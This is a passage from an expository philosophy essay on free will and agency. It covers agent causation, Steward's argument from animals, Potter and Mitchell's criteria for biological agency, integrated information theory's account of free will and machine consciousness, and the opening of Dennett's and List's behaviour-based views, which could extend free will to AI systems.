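An agent-causalist can answer that Anna changes. At 8.10 she had not yet thought about how to spend the evening, so she couldn't yet choose. On Clarke's combined view, her reasons also cause the choice, and they occur at particular times. This doesn't explain why she chose at exactly 8.15 and not ten seconds later, but undetermined causes generally leave something like this unexplained. If physicists are right that radioactive decay is undetermined, nothing explains why an atom decays at one moment and not the next. Broad's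 objection therefore shows that agent causation is unusual, but probably not that it is impossible.

A related worry is that Anna must also cause her own causing, then cause that, and so on. Chisholm suggested in 1971 that a person who makes her arm rise thereby also brings about the event of her making it rise, without a separate act. Pereboom adapts this suggestion by arguing that her making her arm rise is her deciding to raise it, so she controls the decision in controlling the movement.

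The luck problem is harder to avoid. Suppose Alice, as a substance, causes what she does in each of van Inwagen's replays. She still tells the truth in about half of the replays and lies in the rest, and nothing before her choice explains why she used her power to tell the truth in one and to lie in another. Van Inwagen concluded that agent causation does not help libertarians.

Pereboom doesn't believe that people have this power, but he defends it against the charge of luck. He argues that the two runs differ in whether Alice causes a true statement or a lie. Her control lies in that causing, so the difference doesn't merely happen to her. He admits that this is controversial. Shabo asked how Alice's choice differs from the output of a radioactive device, and the agent-causalist can now answer that Alice causes the choice, while a device produces the output. But this answer is of little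 help to a critic who doesn't already understand how a person can cause something without any event in her causing it.

Pereboom rejects libertarian agent causation because it fits badly with physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic, undetermined choices that move matter in the brain should sooner or later produce movements the laws do not allow. The problem remains if the laws are probabilistic. If each action in a large class has a physical component with a 0.32 probability of occurring, we should expect about 3,200 occurrences in 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47. The total should therefore almost always fall between about 3,060 and 3,340. If agents settle each case by a power of their own, their choices would stay within that range only by what Pereboom calls a wild coincidence.

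O'Connor's account suggests a reply. If Anna's reasons give *her* a 0.32 inclination to act, and her reasons depend on her brain, then it is no coincidence that her choices match the physical probabilities. The reply works, but it makes agent causation impossible to detect. Her choices follow the same pattern that physical chance alone would produce, so someone who watched the replays would have no reason to mention her power. An agent-causalist who thinks this power makes an observable difference has to predict that matter in brains departs from the statistics physicists expect.

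Agent causation can also be deterministic. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have defended versions in which the agent, as a substance, causes her action, and earlier causes determine that she will. Since such an agent could obey deterministic laws, Pereboom's objection from physics does not apply. Pereboom is open to this as an account of action but still denies that anyone has the free will that basic desert requires.

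### Steward's animals

Helen Steward, a British philosopher, moved the discussion from people to animals in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). Her argument has three premises:

1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
2. If there are animals that move themselves, the future is open.
3. There are animals that move themselves.

It follows that determinism is false. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Steward thinks that when a cat walks round a table, it settles at that moment whether its leg moves and which way it goes. If the state of the universe a million years ago had already fixed these things, the cat would have nothing left to settle, and the movements would happen in the cat without the cat making them.

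Van Inwagen's consequence argument concludes that determinism rules out free will. Steward's argument reaches a similar conclusion about agency without mentioning blame or moral choice. If she is right, determinism would rule out even the modest agency of a cat, so her opponents can't dismiss the problem as one about an inflated idea of human freedom.

Many philosophers will think it too hasty to argue from a walking cat to the falsity of determinism, a thesis about physics. Pereboom agrees with Steward that settling involves making a difference, but he denies that this requires an open future. Even in a deterministic world, it may be true that the cat would have gone another way if it had not been hungry, and he thinks this can be enough for its hunger to make the difference. Steward's defenders can answer that the cat would then only pass on a difference made by the distant past. This is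 again the dispute about sourcehood, which the cat example does not make easier to resolve.

Steward is also among the philosophers who think the agent disappears from *every* event-causal theory of action, including deterministic ones. Pereboom has some sympathy with this but considers it the weaker argument. A determinist can reply that an agent's reasons are almost never equally balanced, and that when they are, she does something like rolling dice in her head. Libertarians can't give this reply, because they think people often choose freely when their reasons leave the outcome open.

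### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Henry Potter, a philosopher, and Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist, worked together at Trinity College Dublin on a version of agent causation that biologists could accept. They see three ways in which a system could fail to be the cause of its own behaviour. Its surroundings might determine what it does, some part inside it might do so, or all the real causing might take place among its smallest constituents. Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria which, taken together, are meant to exclude all three:

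1. Thermodynamic autonomy: the system has a physical boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings. A cell's membrane keeps out most of what happens around it, while receptors in the membrane register a chemical outside without letting the chemical in.
2. Persistence: the system lasts long enough to have effects. A rock lasts because it is hard. An organism lasts by working, constantly replacing its own material while preserving the pattern.
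3. Endogenous activity: the system starts its own activity and uses information from outside to adjust it. The activity that a particular task adds in the relevant areas of the human brain is typically only 1–2% of what was going on there already.
4. Holistic integration: the parts influence one another so much that no single part explains what the system does. Biologists can trace the pathway by which a bacterium detects food and swims towards it, but the metabolic state of the whole cell changes how that pathway works.
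5. Low-level indeterminacy: the exact physical state of the system and the laws of physics do not fix its next state.
6. Multiple realisability: many different microscopic arrangements amount to the same higher-level state and have the same effect. A neuron usually fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, whatever the precise timing of each.
7. Historicity: evolution and learning have shaped the system, and this history gives its internal states their meaning. A food chemical means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors survived by swimming towards it.
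8. Agent-level normativity: things are good or bad for the system as a whole. Natural selection favours or eliminates the whole animal, so its nervous system evolved to detect what matters to the animal and not to individual neurons.

An organism can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. The historical criterion is especially important because Potter and Mitchell want to explain how a physical system can act for reasons. A change in a bacterium's receptors triggers its turn towards food. Explaining why the bacterium has a structure that responds to the change in this way involves millions of generations of history, which no description of the cell at a single instant contains. Mitchell says in *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will* that such a bacterium does things for reasons even though it isn't aware of them.

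Potter and Mitchell think that free will requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons as well as agent causation, so they do not think that bacteria have free will.

Event-causal theorists can accept nearly everything in the list and still say that an integrated organism with a long history is a collection of events. Potter and Mitchell answer that only an agent can have a belief or an intention, and that when all of an agent's states work together with the meaning their history has given them, this "just is agent causation". The power they describe is therefore much less exotic than O'Connor's. Pereboom says that his objection does not apply to a view on which events wholly constitute causation by the agent, as long as the agent's causing does not *reduce* to causing by events. Potter and Mitchell need to show that it does not reduce, and the holistic integration of organisms may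 not be enough to show this. The parts of many storms also strongly affect one another, but few people would conclude that a storm causes things in a way that events in the storm do not.

Their account also does little to resolve the businesswoman's tie. Her whole brain, body and history leave both choices open, so naming the whole system as the cause does not explain what settled the choice. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, devotes a chapter to this objection and to several kinds of luck objection. He develops a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent has enough control over which she takes, and he concludes that her choices are neither predetermined nor lucky. Mitchell said in an interview with the podcast Brain Inspired that the question of choice still worried him after he had finished his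 book, because it is hard to escape the thought that the physical machinery is simply working.

### Chance and causal exclusion in *Free Agents*

That book, *Free Agents* (2023), follows the evolution of agency from the first cells to human beings. Mitchell defends free will and holds that thoughts are patterns of neural activity, with nothing immaterial added. Closer to Truth's *Mitchell’s Free Agents*, a summary that Mitchell checked in December 2025, quotes his remark that "the 'ghost' is the machine at work".

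Mitchell thinks that if the lowest-level laws and the present positions of particles fixed everything, an organism's organisation could not influence what happens. Quantum physics, however, seems to leave several futures possible. Most systems drift into one of them, but natural selection has preserved organisms whose structure keeps their activity within patterns that help them survive, and learning refines those patterns during an animal's life. Organisms stay within these patterns through thresholds, feedback loops and connections that make most microscopic fluctuations irrelevant and allow a few to have effects, not by steering individual particles. According to Brain Inspired's summary of the book, indeterminacy made the capacity for free will possible in the first place, but free will does not need it at every moment. Brains can also draw on their own randomness when that is useful.

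Mitchell uses multiple realisability to answer Kim's causal exclusion argument. Suppose a pattern of neural activity, A, leads to an action, X, and on one occasion a microscopic arrangement, A′, makes up that pattern. Kim asks why A′ isn't the whole cause of X. Potter and Mitchell reply that if A′ had not occurred, a slightly different arrangement, A″, might have made up the same pattern, and X would still have followed. But if A had not occurred, X would not have followed. They conclude that X depends on the pattern rather than the microscopic details, and that the pattern has this effect because of what it means to the organism.

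This is a good answer for anyone who identifies causes with difference-makers, but it depends little on indeterminacy. The same reasoning works in a deterministic system, where it can also be true that A″ would have led to X. Microscopic indeterminacy also doesn't clearly give an organism's structure an additional causal role. A pipe constrains where water flows without breaking any law of physics, but a complete microscopic description of the situation would include the pipe. A complete description of a brain would likewise include its thresholds and connections, so the probabilities of what happens next would already reflect them.

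The reply also applies to computers. A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0 so that small physical differences don't change the output. If patterns cause a person's actions because the microscopic details could have varied without changing those actions, then program states cause a computer's outputs for the same reason. Having higher-level causes therefore doesn't distinguish organisms from machines.

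### What these theories imply for machines

O'Connor's emergent power does not obviously require living tissue, but his theory does not help engineers produce it, since nobody knows which structures would do so. There is also reason to doubt that ordinary computers have it, because engineers design chips so that the components' behaviour accounts for every step. An irreducible power of the whole machine would show up, if at all, as a fault. Steward's premises more plainly imply that a machine whose past fixes all its outputs settles nothing.

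Potter and Mitchell say explicitly that living things need not be the only agents, but Mitchell is sceptical about language models. In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, a conversation with Robert Yang of the company Altera, Mitchell (2025) says that larger language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence because they are not alive, are not anchored in the world, can't die and have no goals.

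Mitchell was much more impressed by what Yang had built. Yang's company put as many as 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. Each has several modules, most of them language models with different instructions: one infers what other characters want, another plans, and another chooses movements. The modules exchange messages in ordinary language, and a software library translates the game's internal code into words, so an agent holding a pickaxe can also talk about it. If nothing interesting happens for a while, a measure of boredom rises and prompts the agent to do something else. Mitchell told Yang that he seemed to be building "artificial life forms or things that are agents". These agents have no metabolism and nothing like a cell membrane. Mitchell's enthusiasm makes more sense if he cares most about whether a system controls its behaviour in pursuit of goals in some environment,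 and being alive is just the only way such systems have arisen so far.

The physiologist Denis Noble and his brother Raymond Noble set a more demanding standard in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025). They argue that only biological agents can bear responsibility, because only they harness chance at every level. Ion channels open and close at random, immune cells mutate rapidly until some of them match an infection, and brains use variability in making decisions. At each level the organism constrains chance without eliminating it. They compare choice in living things to poker, where players read one another and improvise, and contrast it with chess. In their view, adding random numbers to a program does not replicate this use of chance. But they accept that a machine could become a responsible or an irresponsible agent if engineers reproduced the constrained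 use of chance at every level. They want governments to regulate research that might produce such a machine by accident.

Their account doesn't make clear why the number of levels matters. An immune system's use of random mutation doesn't help make a person responsible for lying. If only constrained chance in decision-making matters, a machine might not need it at other levels.

### Jaeger's case that agency is not computation

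Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, and four co-authors go further and deny that any algorithm could be an agent (Jaeger, Riedl et al., 2024, *Naturalizing relevance realization*). They begin by contrasting the "small world" of an algorithm, in which someone has precisely defined every problem in advance, with the "large world" of organisms, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and any of indefinitely many features might matter. An animal has to work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem.

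Relevance depends on goals. A smell matters to a fox because the fox needs food to survive. According to Jaeger and colleagues, an organism has goals of its own because it continually manufactures itself and is always in danger of falling apart. They say machines have only the purposes that people give them, so an algorithm never faces the problem of relevance. They also argue that no algorithm could fully capture how an organism determines what is relevant, because the organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it perceives partly define one another. A computer may simulate this process, but in their view that doesn't make it an agent. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger had already recommended that people stop using the term "AI agent".

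The comparison with simulation is less convincing for systems that act in the world. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but an AI agent that buys Anna a cinema ticket spends her money. It is also unclear whether such a system lives in a small world in any sense that matters. Its inputs always arrive in a fixed format, as strings of symbols, but the web pages and messages it reads can be about almost anything, and it has to pick out the few that bear on her evening. Jaeger and colleagues would say that it only mimics a sense of relevance taken from human writing. They may be right, but their reason would be that nothing matters to the machine, so their case against machine agency depends heavily on the claim about goals and self-maintenance. Even a proof that no algorithm captures the agency of organisms would not rule out another kind of agency.

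### Is self-maintenance a condition of agency?

We can't answer this question from the usual examples. *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* lists human beings, cats and crows as clear cases of free agents, and stones, tables and thermostats as clear cases of things that are not. The agents are all alive, but they also learn, plan and adapt their behaviour to new situations, and the non-agents do none of these things. We need cases that have life or flexible behaviour but not both.

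Self-maintenance is not sufficient for agency. A candle flame draws in its own fuel and oxygen and keeps itself far from equilibrium, and no one thinks it has reasons. A biological process can also help build and sustain an organism without being something the organism does on purpose. Potter argues that there is no good evidence that embryos literally control their own development on purpose.

It is harder to say whether self-maintenance is necessary for agency. People and animals pursue goals that conflict with their own survival. A honeybee dies after stinging a mammal, and a hunger striker may starve for a political cause. A defender of self-maintenance can reply that such goals exist only because evolution produced creatures that maintain themselves. This is true, but it concerns where the capacity for goals came from. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced Anna's cells with durable parts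 that never needed food or repair, and she went on weighing books against films as before. It would be strange to say that she stopped being an agent when her last cell was replaced. Someone might answer that she keeps her goals because of her history as a living thing, but then her agency depends on that history rather than on maintaining herself now.

Machines can have a relevant kind of history. Training changes a model according to the results of its behaviour, roughly as natural selection changed bacteria over many generations. Jaeger and colleagues object that the developers choose what counts as a good result, but no animal chose its hunger or fear either. A better objection is that the consequences of a machine's mistakes fall on someone else. A bacterium that swims the wrong way starves, but when an AI agent buys the wrong ticket, Anna loses an evening and the agent loses nothing.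 This seems a strong reason to doubt that the machine meets the last of Potter and Mitchell's criteria, that things can be good or bad *for* it. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the machine acts towards a goal, since people often work hard at tasks that benefit only someone else.

Researchers who start from machines tend to leave self-maintenance out of their definitions. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, thinks AI researchers use the word too loosely and proposes to reserve it for systems that can act autonomously and that things can be "up to". Her definition is close to what Steward and Mitchell care about, but it doesn't mention metabolism.

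Engineers could separate the two ideas by building two robots that were identical except that one had to find its own energy and replace its own worn parts, while the other ran on mains power and had a maintenance crew. Jaeger and colleagues would probably not count the first robot as fully self-manufacturing, since it would not produce its whole organisation as a cell does, but it would have something to lose. If the two robots planned, learned and chose in the same way, it would be hard to explain why only the first was an agent.

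## Free will in integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether a robot is conscious or free depends only on the causal structure of its hardware, not on whether it maintains itself or plans. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed IIT since 2004, and no other leading theory of consciousness comes with such a detailed account of free will. In the essay *Only what exists can cause* (2022, since revised), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue that people have free will "in a genuine sense" and that they, rather than their neurons, cause their actions.

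### From experience to causal power

IIT starts from experience, not from the brain or behaviour. Its "zeroth axiom" is that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt, because doubting is also an experience. Tononi and colleagues add five more axioms, properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They pair each axiom with a postulate, a requirement that the physical system underlying the experience must meet. They define physical existence as causal power, meaning that something exists physically if it can affect things and be affected by them in ways an observer could check by manipulating it.

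| Property | In Anna's experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for her | It must affect itself and be affected by itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state must pick out a particular cause and effect within it |
| Integration | She sees her room as one scene, not as two separate halves | The whole must have causal power that its separate parts lack |
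| Exclusion | Her visual field has a border and doesn't extend behind her head | It must consist of a definite set of units, no more and no fewer |
| Composition | She sees a hand, a book, and the hand on the book | Groups of units within it must have causes and effects that can overlap |

Tononi and colleagues offer the postulates as a good physical explanation of the axioms, but the axioms do not logically imply them, so a critic can accept the axioms and reject the postulates.

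The postulates lead to a measure, which a researcher would calculate in five steps:

1. Describe the system as a set of units that are each on or off. For every state the system could be in, find the probability of every possible next state. Four units have 16 states, so this takes a table of 16 × 16 = 256 probabilities.
2. Find the cause and the effect within the system that its present state picks out most strongly.
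3. Cut the system into parts and see how much of this causal power is lost. Do this for every possible cut and keep the result for the one that does the least damage, adjusting for the size of the cut. This result is the system's integrated information, φ.
4. Repeat this for every overlapping set of units, and at finer and coarser grains. The set with the highest φ is called a complex, and it excludes every set that overlaps with it.
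5. Within the complex, work out the causes and effects of every group of units and how they overlap. Adding up the irreducibility of all these elements gives a second number, Φ.

For example, suppose each of two switches usually moves to the position the other was in a moment ago. If we cut the connection from the first to the second, we can no longer use the pair's present state to predict where the second will be, so the cut has destroyed some causal power. If each switch instead copied only its own last position, the cut would change nothing, so the pair's φ would be zero and IIT would count them as two separate things. A system in which influence runs in only one direction, with no loops, also has a φ of zero.

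IIT then identifies an experience with the causal structure found in step 5. The structure's form is what the experience is like, and Φ is the amount of consciousness.

### Why Anna acts and her neurons don't

Tononi and colleagues call a complex with its causal structure an intrinsic entity, meaning that it exists for itself, or "absolutely". A rock exists only relative to someone who can observe it, since there is nothing it is like to be a rock. The same is true of Anna's body, which overlaps with her main complex but has a lower φ. They think this complex lies mostly towards the back of her cerebral cortex. The rest of her brain contains only tiny entities, which they call "dust". When she falls into dreamless sleep, the complex breaks up and nobody is there in the absolute sense, although a friend could still watch her body breathing.

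The argument for free will builds on this:

1. Anna's experience is identical with the causal structure of her main complex.
2. A set of units can support only one entity that exists absolutely, the one with the highest φ.
3. So while she is conscious, her experience exists absolutely and the neurons in her main complex do not.
4. Only what exists absolutely can, properly speaking, cause anything.
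5. Her decision to read is part of her experience, and a causal analysis traces her hand's movement back to it.
6. So Anna causes the movement, and her neurons do not.

Tononi and colleagues thus reverse Kim's exclusion argument, so that the conscious decision excludes competing smaller-scale physical causes. They allow that a model of Anna's neurons could predict her movement, but deny that prediction shows causation. If one event topples two parallel rows of dominoes, we can predict falls in both rows from the fall of a domino in the first, but that domino causes falls only in its own row.

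Consciousness is not enough for free will. Tononi and colleagues add four requirements, each with an example of someone who lacks it:

- **Alternatives.** A driver on an empty highway, absorbed in music, is conscious and controls the car. She has no choice in mind until she wonders whether to turn off for a snack.
- **Reasons.** A man whose upbringing has thoroughly indoctrinated him sees two options but picks the "right" one automatically, without ever having considered why.
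- **Decision.** A woman is about to vote when someone uses a magnetic field to make the neurons involved in her decision fire. The resulting vote does not express her will.
- **Control.** A man decides for good reasons to stop drinking, but an overwhelming urge defeats him. The urge counts as an outside force even if it comes from his own brain, because it starts outside his main complex.

Many compatibilists would accept something like these four requirements. IIT adds the claim that the person who meets them is the real cause of the action.

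### A fork in the mind

Libertarians require more than one possible future, but Tononi and colleagues require "a fork in the mind", a single conscious thought that contains both options. If chance events in the driver's brain left two routes open to her while she was listening to the music, she would still not be choosing between them. Tononi and colleagues accept that a computer with a precise model of someone's neurons might one day predict which charity she will choose. In their view this would not threaten her freedom, because her reasons would still cause her decision. Someone with strong reasons should make the same choice every time in the same circumstances, so in van Inwagen's replays a free Alice could tell the truth in all 1,001 runs.

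They criticise Kane for adding chance to what the past has already produced, but they keep a version of his self-forming actions. Someone who decides to study medicine changes the connections in her brain, and with them her later reasons and values. They call such a decision a self-changing action and say it is free because a conscious being caused it, whether or not it was determined.

They think indeterminism matters over longer periods, because small undetermined events accumulate and leave the distant future open for free actions to steer. If determinism were true, they say, nothing could ever have gone differently. But they think Anna's brain is probably close to deterministic over the few seconds of her choice, so by the same reasoning she could hardly have chosen differently tonight. They don't explain why determinism would matter over decades but not over seconds. They could answer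 that her earlier free actions shaped the brain that now settles her choice. But those actions were also nearly determined when she performed them, so van Inwagen's consequence argument applies to each of them too.

IIT is therefore hard to place among the standard positions on free will. Its account of a single choice is close to compatibilism. Yet IIT also requires some indeterminism for anything to exist absolutely, because each unit must have an alternative state with a probability above zero. Taken strictly, this requirement implies that a fully deterministic universe would contain no conscious beings and so no free ones. Free will would then be incompatible with determinism, but for a reason that has little to do with the ability to do otherwise.

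### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

If consciousness depends on causal structure, two systems could behave identically although only one of them is conscious. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, constructed such a pair: a system of four logic gates, and a simple computer of 117 units, with a clock, memory registers and a stored program, that simulated the gates. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, the computer needs eight updates to work out each step, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the four gates indefinitely.

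The four gates form a single complex, with a high Φ for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and divides into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system with a very different causal structure, the computer's own structure stayed simple and much the same. Treating groups of components as larger units did not change this result, and neither would a bigger computer of the same design, because its causal influences would still pass through narrow bottlenecks. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without having our experience.

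Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had earlier defended this conclusion in *Consciousness* by pointing out that a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. A functionalist, who thinks that consciousness depends on what a system does, can reply that a simulated calculator really adds. The analogy supports their conclusion only if consciousness is more like gravity than like arithmetic, which is the point in dispute.

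The result means that a conventional computer is not an "autonomous agent", a term Tononi and colleagues reserve for intrinsic entities that affect the world. If an AI agent running on such a computer buys Anna a ticket, many tiny causes in the hardware lead to the purchase, but the system as a whole does not properly cause it and is not responsible. They say this has important legal implications but do not work them out. The AI agent might still be an intentional agent. Tononi and colleagues allow that things without absolute existence can be useful in explanations, as when we say that a rock crushed a car.

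They leave open what would follow for neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the organisation of the brain, and for quantum computers. Marshall and colleagues propose to build a model of a neuromorphic computer, have it simulate a simple system and calculate the model's Φ. They expect one of three results: almost no causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a rich structure that matches it. The second result would be especially awkward for machine free will, because the machine would be conscious but would not experience the options it was comparing.

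This makes responsibility depend on hardware, which many people will find hard to accept. The same program could deliberate in the same way on two kinds of chip, and only one of the machines might be to blame for the result. *AI and Consciousness*, by contrast, reads IIT as unusually liberal about machine consciousness, so that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and engineers could easily build highly conscious ones. The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because the computer's 24 complexes each have a little Φ, and a system with the right wiring could have a great deal of it without doing anything intelligent. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 paper that sets out the current mathematics, even allows that a system stuck permanently in one state might be vividly conscious.

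### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

*Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist* objects that Tononi and colleagues assume that consciousness has causal power, which they need to prove. Descartes may have been right that nobody can doubt their own experience, but it does not follow that experience causes anything. IIT connects the two claims by defining physical existence as causal power and then identifying experience with a structure of such power. According to the paper, this argument is either circular or a form of dualism that separates conscious beings from everything else. *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* also describes the causal power of consciousness as an assumption of IIT, made because experience is more certain than matter.

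The charge of circularity is partly fair. If IIT is correct, experience does have causal power, and Tononi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of free will depends on the theory. But step 4 of the argument needs more support than IIT gives it. "Only what exists can cause" seems obvious in the ordinary sense of "exists", and neurons exist in that sense. Step 4 is the stronger claim that only what exists *absolutely* can cause. By the essay's own definition, neurons also exist physically, since researchers calculate φ from how such units respond when their neighbours change. If these units have enough causal power to reveal an experience, it is hard to see why they could not move a hand.

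The domino analogy doesn't close this gap. The two rows are separate, so a domino in one does not cause falls in the other, and removing it would leave the other row unaffected. But interfering with the neurons in Anna's main complex may well change how her hand moves.

The critical paper also objects that IIT involves the kind of double causation that Kim's argument rules out. Tononi and colleagues can answer that the neurons do not exist alongside the decision. But this answer requires that some of Anna's neurons stop existing as entities in their own right when she wakes up. Someone who finds that less plausible than ordinary brain science has a reason to reject IIT's argument for free will, even if φ measures consciousness perfectly.

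### Can experiments test IIT?

Marshall and colleagues, who include some of IIT's main developers, cite several kinds of evidence for the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people can lose it and remain conscious. IIT attributes this to the cerebellum's wiring, which consists largely of separate modules with few loops between them. During some seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together and consciousness disappears, which fits IIT because the brain then has few available states. IIT also inspired a clinical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The result reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury.

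This success supports the general idea that consciousness needs both variety and integration more than it supports IIT's exact theory. The test does not calculate φ, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that many newer theories also claim to explain why consciousness needs both. IIT's more distinctive prediction is that neurons that could fire but happen not to should still contribute to experience, while neurons prevented from firing should not.

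A deeper objection comes from a mathematical fact that IIT's developers accept. For any system with loops whose units have discrete states, engineers could in principle build a system without loops that responds to every input in the same way but has a φ of zero. If the first system were a person who reported seeing red, the second would make the same report, although according to IIT it would see nothing. Since experimenters depend on reports and other behaviour to tell who is conscious of what, it seems that no experiment could show IIT to be right about the second system. A 2019 paper used this argument, known as the unfolding argument, to conclude that theories like IIT cannot explain consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) cites it among the work on whether a simulated mind could be conscious.

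*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that the dispute will be settled by which theory best explains human consciousness, not by how sophisticated machines become, and that a theory that succeeds with people can be extended to cases we cannot check. Scientists often reason this way, but if a functionalist theory explained the human evidence equally well, it and IIT would disagree only about systems unlike us, such as computers, and we could not use the human evidence to choose between them. IIT's conclusions about machines are therefore much less secure than its account of the cerebellum.

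In 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter that called IIT pseudoscience. According to *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, the signatories objected to its panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present far beyond animals with brains, and to the consequences for coma patients, fetuses and lab-grown brain tissue. The paper criticizes IIT's account of free will, but it treats the accusation of pseudoscience as odd because many other theories of consciousness have similar implications.

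### The 2025 test against global workspace theory

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of IIT, which compared its predictions with those of global neuronal workspace theory. According to workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

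The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few target images. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. They tested three predictions.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Main result |
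|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about what people see? | Mostly at the back of the cortex; adding the front should not help | The prefrontal cortex should carry it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the front carried little or no information about which way a face was turned. Adding the front did not help |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration. None of 655 at the front showed the predicted double response |
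| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back of the cortex, for as long as the image lasts | The front with areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back. The planned measure found no link to the front in the electrode data, but a second measure did |

IIT did better on the first two questions, although information about the direction of a face faded from the back of the cortex after about half a second, contrary to its prediction. The third result is more damaging because IIT holds that connections within the network determine what someone experiences, and the lasting synchrony its supporters had predicted did not appear. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results seriously challenge both theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* similarly reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, and attributes much of this to gaps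 in what researchers can measure.

The experiment tested IIT supporters' expectations about where and how the brain produces consciousness, which they could revise while keeping the mathematics. It did not test φ itself, or whether conscious decisions cause actions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice.

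### Tracing an action back to its cause

Tononi and colleagues also propose an experiment on free will. In each of four conditions, a participant's hand moves:

1. A tap on a tendon in the arm triggers a reflex.
2. A magnetic pulse stimulates the motor cortex.
3. The participant moves whenever she feels the urge, as in Libet's experiments.
4. The participant moves to choose which charity will receive a donation, after thinking about it.

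Researchers would record the activity leading up to the movement and trace its causes backwards. IIT predicts that in the first two conditions the causes will not lead back to the main complex. In the third they should lead back to a small part of the complex, with weak causal strength, and in the fourth to a larger part, with greater strength. Tononi and colleagues suggest that causal strength could measure how much free will went into a decision.

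At present nobody can carry out the full analysis. Even the 117-unit computer has 2¹¹⁷ possible states, about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and researchers could analyse it only because its bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Brains would require approximations, but Marshall and colleagues write that the existing ones have not been systematically validated against φ and so cannot reliably test the theory. Researchers could do exact calculations for simulated creatures with very small brains, but they could not ask such a creature whether it felt free.

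The fourth condition poses a risk for IIT. Its supporters expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, not on the frontal areas involved in planning and control. If the causes of a carefully considered donation were traced to frontal areas outside the main complex, the decision would have the same status as the drinker's urge, a force from outside the person. Tracing them to the main complex would be encouraging but would not establish step 4, because someone who thinks that neurons do all the causing can also expect a considered choice to involve more of the conscious brain than a reflex does.

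## Free will as a capacity that explains behaviour, in people and in AI systems

Integrated information theory (IIT) makes free will depend on how the hardware is wired, and so rules it out for anything that runs on a conventional computer. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List start from behaviour instead. They argue that if we cannot make sense of what a system does without treating it as making choices, we have good reason to think it does make them, whatever it is made of. Machines can meet this standard much more easily than those of IIT or most libertarian theories, and at least one philosopher thinks that some AI agents already have free will by its standards.

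### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and expect the thing to do what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing chess against a computer more or less has to take the intentional stance. She can't follow the currents in the chip and probably doesn't know the program, so she looks for the computer's best move and expects it to play that.

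Dennett defined agency by predictive success. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. Dennett also pointed out that a human being is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless little robot. So if people are agents, having mindless parts can't by itself rule out agency in a machine.

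List keeps Dennett's method but thinks many people will find Dennett's definition of agency too dependent on the interpreter. He treats explanatory success as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but they don't think gravity consists in the usefulness of that explanation. So List, unlike Dennett, can allow that a system might be easy to predict from the intentional stance and still not be an agent.

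### List's three conditions

On List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of belief-like and desire-like states.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action it could take.
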